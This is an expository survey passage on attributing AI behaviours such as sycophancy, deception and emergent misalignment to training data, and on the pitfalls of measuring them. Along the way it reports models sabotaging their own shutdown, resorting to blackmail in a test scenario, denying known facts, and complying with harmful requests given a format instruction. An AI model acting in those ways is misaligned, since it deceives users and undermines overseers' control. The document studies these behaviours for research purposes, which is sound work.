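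Heo and colleagues compared the ordinary influence estimate and their corrected one with the results of retraining, on six combinations of dataset and model up to the image classifier ResNet-9. The corrected estimate was substantially better at ranking the effects of removing groups of examples. They also used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, penalising examples that duplicated ones already chosen. This gave the best results on five of seven tasks, whereas choosing by ordinary influence scores did worse in the same setting than choosing at random. But like the ordinary formula, the corrected one gives zero for examples that the model fits perfectly.

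Sums can also hide disagreement within a group. A total near zero might mean that every example has little influence, or that large influences cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, split groups of training examples into two clusters with similar estimated effects and gave each cluster its own weight. In one group of handwritten digits, the clusters pushed the loss in opposite directions for several of the ten digits. In these experiments, ordinary sums ranked groups accurately, and their errors were mainly in the sizes of the effects. For a simple classifier with 30% of its data removed, using two weights instead of one raised R², a measure of how closely predicted sizes match reference sizes, from 0.891 to 0.945. The reference sizes came from the proximal Bregman response function, the local adjustment that influence functions approximate, so the gain may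 not carry over to retraining.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a whole set of training examples at once instead of summing individual scores. The score is the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when the set is missing, so near-duplicates don't each get full credit. It measures how much the set reduced uncertainty but not the direction in which it changed the prediction, so a developer would still have to find out whether a high-scoring set encouraged or discouraged flattery.

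### Asking about groups

A developer can avoid much of this by asking about groups of examples from the start. Removing the thousand flattering examples together shows the full 19-point effect, which doesn't have to be divided among them. Decisions about data often concern whole collections anyway. If there are few enough groups, the developer can also test combinations. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and three groups allow only eight possible training sets.

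Retraining once per group can still take too much computation. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) instead train the finished image generator further so that it forgets one group, such as an artistic style. They then compare how well the original and altered generators account for a given image. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified the most influential group more reliably than adding up scores for individual images or measuring similarity.

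However, the answer depends on how the developer groups the examples. In the two-out-of-three case, suppose B and C come from the same website and the developer treats them as one group. Removing that group eliminates the behaviour, so its leave-one-out effect is 1. Its Shapley value is also 1, and A's falls from 1/3 to 0, although nothing about the data or the training has changed. A bad grouping can also bring back the original problem. If 500 of the flattering examples come from one forum and 500 from another, grouping by forum gives two leave-one-out effects of zero.

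When suppliers are paid by Shapley value, they have a reason to change how their data is grouped. Each forum's Shapley value is 9.5 points. If one forum splits into five companies with 100 examples each, there are six suppliers, any one of which would be enough. The other forum's share drops to 3.2 points, and the five companies collect 15.8 between them. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They propose valuing a group at the sum of its members' individual Shapley values, and prove that this is the only rule that satisfies the usual fairness conditions and is unaffected by how other suppliers are divided. Each forum then gets 9.5 points however the other is organised. But the result still depends on what counts as one example. If a forum posted every example twice, it would supply 1,000 of the 1,500 examples, and its share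 would rise to two thirds.

Groups can also overlap. Murata and colleagues assume that every training example belongs to exactly one group, and leave overlaps to future work. For example, a flattering reply about someone's code belongs to both the flattery group and the programming group. A developer can measure the effect of removing either group, but can't add the two effects together, because each includes the removal of that reply.

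## What counts as the behaviour to be explained

A developer who has decided which examples to remove and how to retrain can still get conflicting answers about what made a model sycophantic, depending on how sycophancy is measured. A score for siding with users' opinions may rise while a score for giving in to their objections falls. The answer also depends on which earlier version the model is compared with, since the same data can make it more sycophantic than one and less sycophantic than another.

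### One reply or a habit

Suppose a user plans to sell their house and invest the money in rare sneakers, and the model calls the plan brilliant. The developer could ask what made the model give that reply or what makes it praise bad plans in general. Researchers usually measure a single reply by the log-probability of its exact wording, and they could measure the habit by the share of flattering answers over many prompts.

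A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the words about houses count as much as the words of praise. Suppose a reply praising a bad plan has 30 tokens, of which 27 concern houses and trainers and three carry the praise. A property guide that raises the log-probability of each of the 27 by 0.01 scores 0.27, while a training example that praises a bad poem and raises each of the other three by 0.05 scores only 0.15. Across replies to 1,000 bad plans on different subjects, the guide raises the log-probability of just one reply and averages 0.00027, while the poem example could still average 0.15.

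The guide's high rank for the single reply is correct, because the guide did make those words more likely, but the developer probably meant to ask something else. One remedy is to subtract the log-probability of a candid reply about the same house and trainers. The guide raises both log-probabilities by about the same amount, so most of its score cancels. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast when they compared "himself" with "herself".

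*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the most influential examples often share many words with the test text. In the paper's own example, a model fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, in a reply that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When the researchers grouped the training data by topic, influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they measured influence on an internal pattern associated with malice instead of on the reply's wording, the highest-scoring groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

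That is one hand-picked reply, and shared wording does not always dominate, as Grosse and colleagues found with their largest model.

A single reply can also depend on chance. If deleting some data cuts the rate of flattery from 31% to 12%, the new model may still flatter this user, and the old one might well have replied candidly. Sampling one reply from each model would probably miss the change, but sampling 1,000 from each would make it obvious.

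### Three meanings of "deceptive"

Suppose a shop's model tells a customer that a heater has never been recalled, when it has. Calling this deceptive could mean any of three things, each with its own measurement and possibly its own cause:

- **The statement is false.** The developer can check this against the facts. The cause might be an out-of-date catalogue in the training data.
- **The model represents the statement as false.** The developer has to establish what the model takes to be true, perhaps by asking in a neutral setting, and then see whether it contradicts itself. The cause might be examples that taught it to stay in character as a salesman.
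- **The model is pursuing a strategy to mislead.** The developer has to vary what the falsehood would achieve, and see whether the model drops it when no sale is at stake or when the customer has already read the recall notice. The cause might be reinforcement learning that rewarded sales.

Deleting the catalogue could correct the false statement without touching a strategy to mislead.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often interpret behaviour as strategic when it has simpler explanations. The same output can come from following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, a rewarded habit of finishing the task, or a goal. They cite a study in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task. If that is right, searching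 the training data for stories about machines that fear death would miss the relevant examples, which are those that taught the models to finish their work.

Poor measurements can also lead a developer to the wrong data. Gupta and colleagues audited a test called DeceptionBench and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to judge the answer. They also warn that detectors trained on a model's internal activity can flag honest text as deceptive if it contains villains, role-play or talk of high stakes. Attribution based on such a detector might find the data that taught the model to write about villains.

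The distinction between saying something false and denying a known fact makes a visible difference in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and scored eight behaviours separately in a benchmark called EMERGE. Some of its hallucination questions invite common misconceptions, while its deception prompts press the model to deny a fact that it has been told or already knows.

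They report each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For Gemma-4-31B, the average change was 0.001 for hallucination and 0.425 for deception. Fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy on these questions but made it much more likely to deny facts. Ministral-3-14B had a change of 0.730 for hallucination, but its score on tests of ability also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its new false statements may reflect lost knowledge.

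The scale makes changes from a high starting point look larger. A deception rate that rises from 60% to 77% gives 0.425, while the same 17-point rise from zero gives 0.17. Deception rates were between 46% and 70% before any fine-tuning, which suggests that many denials come from obeying the prompt. The benchmark does not vary whether a denial achieves anything, so it can't show whether the denials are strategic.

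### Sycophancy after each stage of training

Yang and colleagues, whose work on three open model families the first section introduced, used three tests that also measure different things:

- **Rebuttal:** the model answers maths and medical questions, and a simulated user argues for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
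- **Opinion:** a user describes their views and asks for the model's. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **Social:** the model responds to personal dilemmas and doubtful assumptions. The score averages four rates, which cover validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing.

The table gives the scores in percent.

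| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
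| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Between pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning, every opinion and social score rose and every rebuttal score fell. Preference training then raised four of the nine scores. Over the stages after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 79.6% to 93.5%, and SmolLM3's rebuttal score fell from 53.4% to 42.6%.

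Most of OLMo 3's increase came after preference training, but half of SmolLM3's decrease came when its developers merged two copies of the model by averaging their parameters. One copy was preference-trained and the other was trained on long texts. The copies scored 48.0% and 50.6%, and the merged model scored 42.6%. Merging uses no training examples, so that change can't be attributed to any.

These results challenge the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from preference data. Yang and colleagues trace this view partly to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In that paper, Sharma and colleagues found that deployed assistants were widely sycophantic, and that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

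That is evidence that preference data reward sycophancy, but the preference training stage as a whole could still have a small or even negative effect on it. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did in all three families, yet rebuttal scores fell during preference training in two of them. Something else in the stage may have made those models better at defending a right answer. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to assume that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but it does not refute the finding about what people prefer.

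### How averaging and baselines change the answer

The rebuttal scores combine results for maths and medicine, which moved in opposite directions. Between pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3's rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6% on maths and rose from 61.2% to 79.6% on medicine. The combined score fell from 59.0% to 50.9% only because the mix of questions also changed. The test counts only answers that were initially right. The published rates imply that maths supplied about a third of these before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, presumably because the model had become better at maths. With the original mix, the combined score would have risen to about 62%.

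The answer to "Did this stage make the model more likely to give in?" can therefore depend on whether the mix stays fixed. One of the four increases during preference training, the 3.3-point overall rise in OLMo 3's rebuttal score, also combines a rise on maths with a fall on medicine.

Even the count of four depends on which rates are averaged. The social score uses four of the seven rates that Yang and colleagues publish for each model. During preference training, Tülu 3's average over those four fell from 74.5% to 73.7%, but its average over all seven rose from 79.1% to 80.6%, mainly because the model avoided direct guidance more often when replying to people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Using all seven rates would raise the count to five out of nine, but preference training would still not be the main source of the social score, since the earlier increases were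 far larger.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. SmolLM3's developers added a stage of training on reasoning, called mid-training, between pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

| SmolLM3's score | After pre-training | After mid-training | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | 65.9% | 24.5% | 53.4% |
| Opinion | 71.4% | 96.1% | 91.8% |

The fine-tuned model gives in to rebuttals less often than the pre-trained model and sides with users' opinions more often, but both differences reverse when it is compared with the mid-trained model. A developer who wants to know what the supervised fine-tuning data added should compare the fine-tuned model with the one that fine-tuning started from, which here is the mid-trained model.

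Pre-trained models are also an awkward baseline because many of their replies are garbled. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the models' social scores from coherent replies only. For OLMo 3, this filter kept 36% of replies to advice questions and 15% of replies to posts about personal conflicts. Without it, the starting score would be 36.9% instead of 52.9%. Part of the rise to 83.9% may come from the model learning to hold a conversation.

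### When a score changed and what changed it

Scores from training stages run in only one order do not show what each stage would have done alone, because overdetermination can hide a later stage's effect. Suppose flattering example answers and flattering preference ratings would each be enough to raise an opinion score from 71% to 92%. Whichever came first would appear to cause the whole rise, and the other would appear to do nothing. SmolLM3's opinion score stayed at 91.8% during preference training, which is equally consistent with overdetermination and with preference data that have no effect.

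A developer could tell these apart by making a second version of each stage's data with the sycophantic answers replaced, then training on all four combinations of original and edited data. If the final score falls only when both stages use edited data, either stage's original data was enough on its own to produce the higher score.

Attributing sycophancy to a training stage also leaves open where that stage's data came from. Yang and colleagues note that much of the supervised fine-tuning data was generated by larger models that had already gone through preference training. Human preferences may therefore have shaped the example answers, and if so, sycophancy did not originate in the stage where it appears. Results from these three model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, also cannot settle whether user ratings caused the GPT-4o episode.

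Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data activated the sycophancy pattern about equally strongly on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Yang's team therefore infer that most exposure to sycophancy probably happened during supervised fine-tuning, though such activation scores are only suggestive.

**What the pattern responds to.** In OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths word problems about invented people. In a typical example, a sceptical farmer called Mr Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report. These problems may have encouraged sycophancy despite their subject, just as training on bad code can encourage broader misbehaviour. But the researchers noticed that high-scoring texts tended to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad", so the pattern may simply respond to those.

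Adding the pattern to a model's internal activity, or subtracting it, tests whether the pattern controls the behaviour. Adding it raised sycophancy, as judged by another model, by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, adding it raised sycophancy by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 3.4, but subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points.

The ranking of datasets can depend on which model is used to score them. The researchers ranked the datasets twice, first using the pre-trained model and then the final one. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.91 for OLMo 3 but 0.18 for Tülu 3, which is too low to distinguish from chance with 29 datasets.

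Retraining without the top-scoring datasets would test whether they contribute to sycophancy. Until someone does that, the evidence that sycophancy often appears before preference training remains much stronger than the evidence about which data produced it.

### How to score emergent misalignment

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a fine-tuned model a small set of open questions. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the misalignment rate is usually the share of coherent answers that score below 30. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% with no change in the model or its data. A gap of a few percentage points between datasets in two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

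The direction of an effect can be more dependable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined a further phase of training that reduced emergent misalignment. Moving the judge's threshold from 20 to 40 raised the average reduction from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but at every threshold at least 96% of runs showed a reduction.

Changing the questions can alter the conclusion more seriously. Domingues and colleagues compared their eight behaviour scores with the misalignment rate on eight open questions from the study that first reported the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 18% of the largest possible increase. Models fine-tuned on one set of faulty maths answers also had a rate of 0.00, but their deception score rose by 31%. A developer who used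 only the eight open questions would conclude that neither dataset caused misalignment.

The single rate is still useful for judging how much a model changed overall. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with the average change in the eight behaviours was 0.84. But it is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the same model was tested on different samples of questions. The larger differences were most often in deception. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so some of these differences may be due to the training run rather than the dataset.

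Filtering out incoherent answers also changes which answers the score covers, much as counting only right answers does in the rebuttal test. Fine-tuning lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were coherent by 26.5 points on average, so the model's scores before and after fine-tuning cover somewhat different sets of answers.

The comparison data need as much attention as the suspect data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. A little safe data appeared to give lasting protection.

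But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested. Their result is stronger evidence against claims of easy and lasting repair, since the risky advice still produced misalignment after the correction. They tested only one model in depth and did not explain why length mattered.

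A better comparison changes only the feature suspected of causing the behaviour. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control model with the same seed on the same prompts, but with good answers instead of bad ones. These 12 controls showed almost no misalignment. The dataset without matched prompts was insecure code, which shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the usual secure-code dataset. A difference between models trained on those two datasets could therefore be partly due to what the prompts asked for.

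Researchers disagree about what counts as harmless data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and judges marked 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues treat this as the background rate from training on anything unusual, but Domingues and colleagues list the same kind of data among those reported to cause emergent misalignment. If insecure code produced a rate of 8% in the same model, the increase would be about 2 percentage points compared with training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, but nearly 8 compared with a model that started near zero.

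## Testing attributions by changing the data and retraining

The most direct way to test a ranking of training data is to delete or alter the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. Training on less data can change a model whichever examples are missing, so the test needs a baseline, and a good one is a model retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random. The test also needs several seeds for each version of the data, because a chance improvement in a single run can be mistaken for an effect of changing the data.

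### Which bad advice does the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all the examples in a harmful dataset contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They used three datasets of about 6,000 questions each, with wrong or unsafe answers about cars, careers or education, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. To measure misalignment, they collected ten answers to each of 44 general questions. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 45% after training on the career advice.

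Paulo and colleagues needed to attribute a general tendency rather than the wording of one reply, so they weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its score and the average score for the same question. Good and bad answers then get weights of opposite sign, and whatever they share, such as being in English or giving advice, mostly cancels out. They scored the training examples with an influence function and also by how closely the directions of the gradients matched. The two methods gave similar results, with the influence function doing slightly better.

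They then removed a fifth of the career examples and retrained 12 times for each version of the data, combining four starting points for the fine-tuned parameters with three data orders. The test therefore measures the effect of removing a group of examples, averaged over fine-tuning runs that all begin from the same earlier model. The researchers compared their rankings with random removal and with a ranking from the safety classifier Wildguard.

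| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to Wildguard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to Wildguard | about 47% |

Each rate comes from 5,280 answers, so the sampling error in the difference between two rates is about 1 percentage point. If the rate also had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the total error would be about 1.6 points, and the 5-point drop would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

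The drop is small compared with the effect of training on the same examples alone. Training on only the most influential 5% of the data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, at least 55 points above the original model. Removing a group four times as large lowered the rate by only 5 points. This is an example of overdetermination in a real training set, since the remaining bad advice was nearly enough to produce the full effect.

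Training on only the least influential 5% of the data raised misalignment to about 20%, so these examples are harmful alone. But removing the least influential fifth from the full dataset made the model more misaligned, so they reduce misalignment when combined with the other examples. Paulo and colleagues also repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. The results hardly changed, so the shorter training that comes with a smaller dataset is unlikely to explain them.

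Removing only the most and least influential data leaves the middle of the ranking untested, so the researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained separate models on each. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell as influence decreased, though not at every step.

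**How harmful a training example is differs from how much it influences the model.** In another experiment, the researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. Wildguard ranked a random bad answer above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence function. Yet removing the fifth of the data with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that Wildguard rated most harmful, so the influence function found fewer of the bad examples, but those it found had more effect on misalignment.

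Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some examples more influential than others. One of the ten most influential career examples advised a user returning from a break to claim to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the ten least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Influential answers tended to be more obviously wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting data by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. This may be partly because some examples are better at teaching the narrow task of giving bad career advice. Models trained only on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

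The most influential examples also differed between models. For the car advice, influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 between most pairs of models. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance in training explains only part of the disagreement between models. When the researchers removed examples from OLMo's data and retrained it, the removals usually had a smaller effect if the examples were chosen using another model's scores instead of OLMo's own. A claim that an example is a major cause of emergent misalignment therefore needs to specify the model.

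### Attributing a trait

Kowal and colleagues deal with the wording of replies by changing the measurement. Their method, Concept Influence, starts with a direction v in the model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as malice or sycophancy. If a is the list of activations at one layer while the model processes an answer, the measurement is the dot product v·a, which is large when the activity points in the trait's direction. The rest is the ordinary influence formula. Giving a training example z slightly more weight changes the measurement in proportion to

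−∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on z and H is the Hessian. Calculating this takes as long as calculating an ordinary influence score. Much simpler methods, which only compare a text's activations with v, often find similar data, and Kowal and colleagues explain why by simplifying the formula:

1. **Ignore curvature.** Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves the dot product of two gradients.
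2. **Look only at the activations.** Both gradients can be written as a change in activations multiplied by a matrix describing how the activations respond to the parameters. There is one such matrix for the test question and one for z. Treating their product as the identity leaves −v·∇ₐℓ, where ∇ₐℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on z.
3. **Replace the gradient with a difference.** The vector −∇ₐℓ points towards activations that would fit the training answer better. A rough substitute is the activations on the training answer minus those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. Multiplying by v gives the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors, directions associated with character traits, had already proposed.
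4. **Drop the model's own answer.** What remains is v·a for the training answer, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

The last step discards information about what the model already does. Suppose one training answer scores 5 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer also scores 5, while another training answer scores 3 and the model's own answer scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, even though it scores no higher than the model's own answer. The projection differences are 0 and 3, so ranking by them puts the second example first.

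The second step makes a stronger assumption by treating the product of the two matrices as the identity. This means that pushing the activations on a training example in some direction pushes those on the test question in the same direction by the same amount. That is plausible when both are medical questions, but much less so when the training example is an arithmetic problem and the test question is about revenge. Emergent misalignment involves generalisation between subjects as different as these.

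The experiments fit this account. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths, each mixed equally with good answers. They ranked the data, removed varying amounts from the top or bottom, retrained, and scored the new models for malice and sycophancy. For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on all four datasets. The projection difference and the vector filter also did well when the training subject was close to the test, but on faulty maths the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples.

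For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and the projection difference beat the influence function on every dataset, and the projection difference was best for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the projection difference did well because it subtracts what the model would have said anyway, and Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5%.

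Selecting data could also make a trait stronger. Kowal and colleagues reported that Qwen's malice score was about 1% after training on all the insecure-code data and about 10% after training on a subset chosen for its influence. A developer who saw only the first score might have judged the data nearly harmless.

These tests compare a model trained on the full mixture with models trained on chosen parts of it. Kowal and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used, so small differences between methods are hard to judge. Another experiment shows that the choice of baseline also matters more in a mixed dataset. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed half the data according to different rankings, and retrained.

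| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share of the risky advice removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe for the trait | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the examples chosen by the influence function seems to have cut misalignment by a third compared with the full mixture, while removing random examples cut it by a quarter. With 800 answers per model, the gap of 1.8 points between them is about the size of its sampling error. A judge that read the examples did best, which is unsurprising because half the data is plainly bad advice. A method can do well on this test by recognising bad answers. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, every answer was bad, so a method had to tell them apart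 by their effects.

Kowal and colleagues also tested a collection of human-written conversations that nobody had deliberately corrupted, though 2 to 3% of them are toxic. Training the Qwen2-7B base model on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The vector filter was both the best and the fastest method in this test. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took about 20 minutes, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian.

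### A harmful habit from preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies an unintended behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. After preference training, it still refused them unless the user added an instruction about the form of the response. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request included a 50-word limit.

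Each example in the preference data has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. Goodfire ranked the examples with a probe, which in this case is a single direction in the model's activations:

1. Find 150 harmful requests with an added instruction that the model refused before preference training and obeyed afterwards.
2. Run both replies to each request through the earlier model, subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply, and average the 150 differences.
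3. For every pair in the preference data, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely this difference points in the same direction as the average from step 2.

The method resembles the projection difference but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Adding the direction to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with an instruction about form, so the direction captured something specific to the habit. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse, so the dataset contained training examples for both compliance and refusal.

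Goodfire then made three kinds of edit to the data and repeated the preference training from the same fine-tuned model. It compared the results with a baseline model retrained on the unmodified data, measuring how often each model gave harmful replies to 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 replies to each prompt.

- **Deletion:** removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs cut the rate by 63%.
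- **Reversal:** keeping those pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected answers cut it by 78%, with a small loss of ability in maths.
- **Dropping suppliers:** 20 language models had written the answers. Removing every pair that contained an answer from any of four suspect models cut the rate by 84%.

These are answers to three different counterfactual questions. At the start of preference training, a reversed pair pushes the model exactly as hard as the original pair but in the opposite direction. If effects added up, reversing the 30,000 pairs would do twice as much as deleting them and cut the rate by 126%, which is impossible. Reversal actually added only 15 points to the effect of deletion. Dropping four of the 20 models that supplied answers is probably a much larger edit than either. If all 20 had supplied answers equally often, it would remove about 37% of the pairs, or roughly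 140,000.

Goodfire compared its probe with two other ways of ranking the data. A language-model judge scored how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, and a version of the gradient method LESS compared each pair's gradient with gradients from the 150 examples of the habit. Removing pairs according to any of the three rankings reduced the habit. The probe reduced it most when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when it removed the fewest. Once Goodfire had built the probe, ranking the data with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge.

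Goodfire does not state how many seeds it used. Each rate is calculated from 12,000 replies, so sampling error is small, and a 63% cut would be very large for a change of seed alone. Smaller gaps, such as those between the rankings or between 78% and 84%, could easily change if someone repeated the training.

### When removing the suspects does nothing

Rosser and Lee at first expected the opposite of what their title suggests, because their methods had worked on the mixture of financial advice. They then studied seven ordinary behaviours that OLMo 3 showed after supervised fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. The last resembles the emotional validation that tests of social sycophancy measure. To save computation, they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 25,000 examples,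 about 1% of the full dataset. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with the same methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

Except for refusal, removing the highest-ranked examples generally did no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less. One removal seemed to suppress the habit of citing ethical theories, and would have looked like a success if only that habit had been measured. But the resulting model's scores on all the other habits were also similar to those of the model before fine-tuning, so the training run had probably just gone badly.

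A further experiment suggests why removal failed. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, most of the same habits appeared, although validation and bold type were weaker and refusal did not increase. They suspect that earlier training had already given the model many of these habits as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations or problems brings that character out. Adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to the coding data did bring refusals back, which is good evidence that training on those examples can make the model refuse.

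If that explanation is right, the fine-tuning data made a difference as a whole, but no particular part of it was needed. The result does not show that the rankings were wrong, because even a perfect ranking would then contain no small group whose removal helps.

Researchers can also take away what an example taught by replacing its answer instead of removing the example. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies three traits of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When a later Gemini model had written the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With the answers from OLMo's own data, it did both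 much less. Negative emotion hardly depended on which model had written the answers, so the researchers concentrated on the other two traits.

The researchers then looked for the prompts that accounted for the difference. For the confusion about dates, they picked out 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's, while keeping Gemini's answers to the rest, removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play, although those results were noisier and many other edits also changed them.

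The question of how much Gemini's answers about dates contributed to the trait therefore has two correct answers, depending on the comparison. They contributed almost nothing compared with having no examples about dates, because the model picked up the trait from Gemini's other answers, but nearly everything compared with OLMo's answers to the same prompts. A developer who tried only deletion would have ruled out these examples as a cause, even though replacing them offered the best chance of a fix.

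Stopping a test at a different time can produce a similar reversal. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the training data behind induction heads, small components that help a language model continue repeated patterns. They retrained Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters with the original seeds and data order, but ignored the updates from at most 10% of the training sequences. Ignoring the most influential sequences delayed the heads, whereas ignoring random ones made almost no difference. But the heads eventually reached similar strength either way. Someone who stopped the test early would therefore conclude that the heads needed those sequences, when further training would show that the sequences only sped up their formation. The researchers conclude that the formation of the heads is a "collective property" of the data.

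### What a successful edit shows

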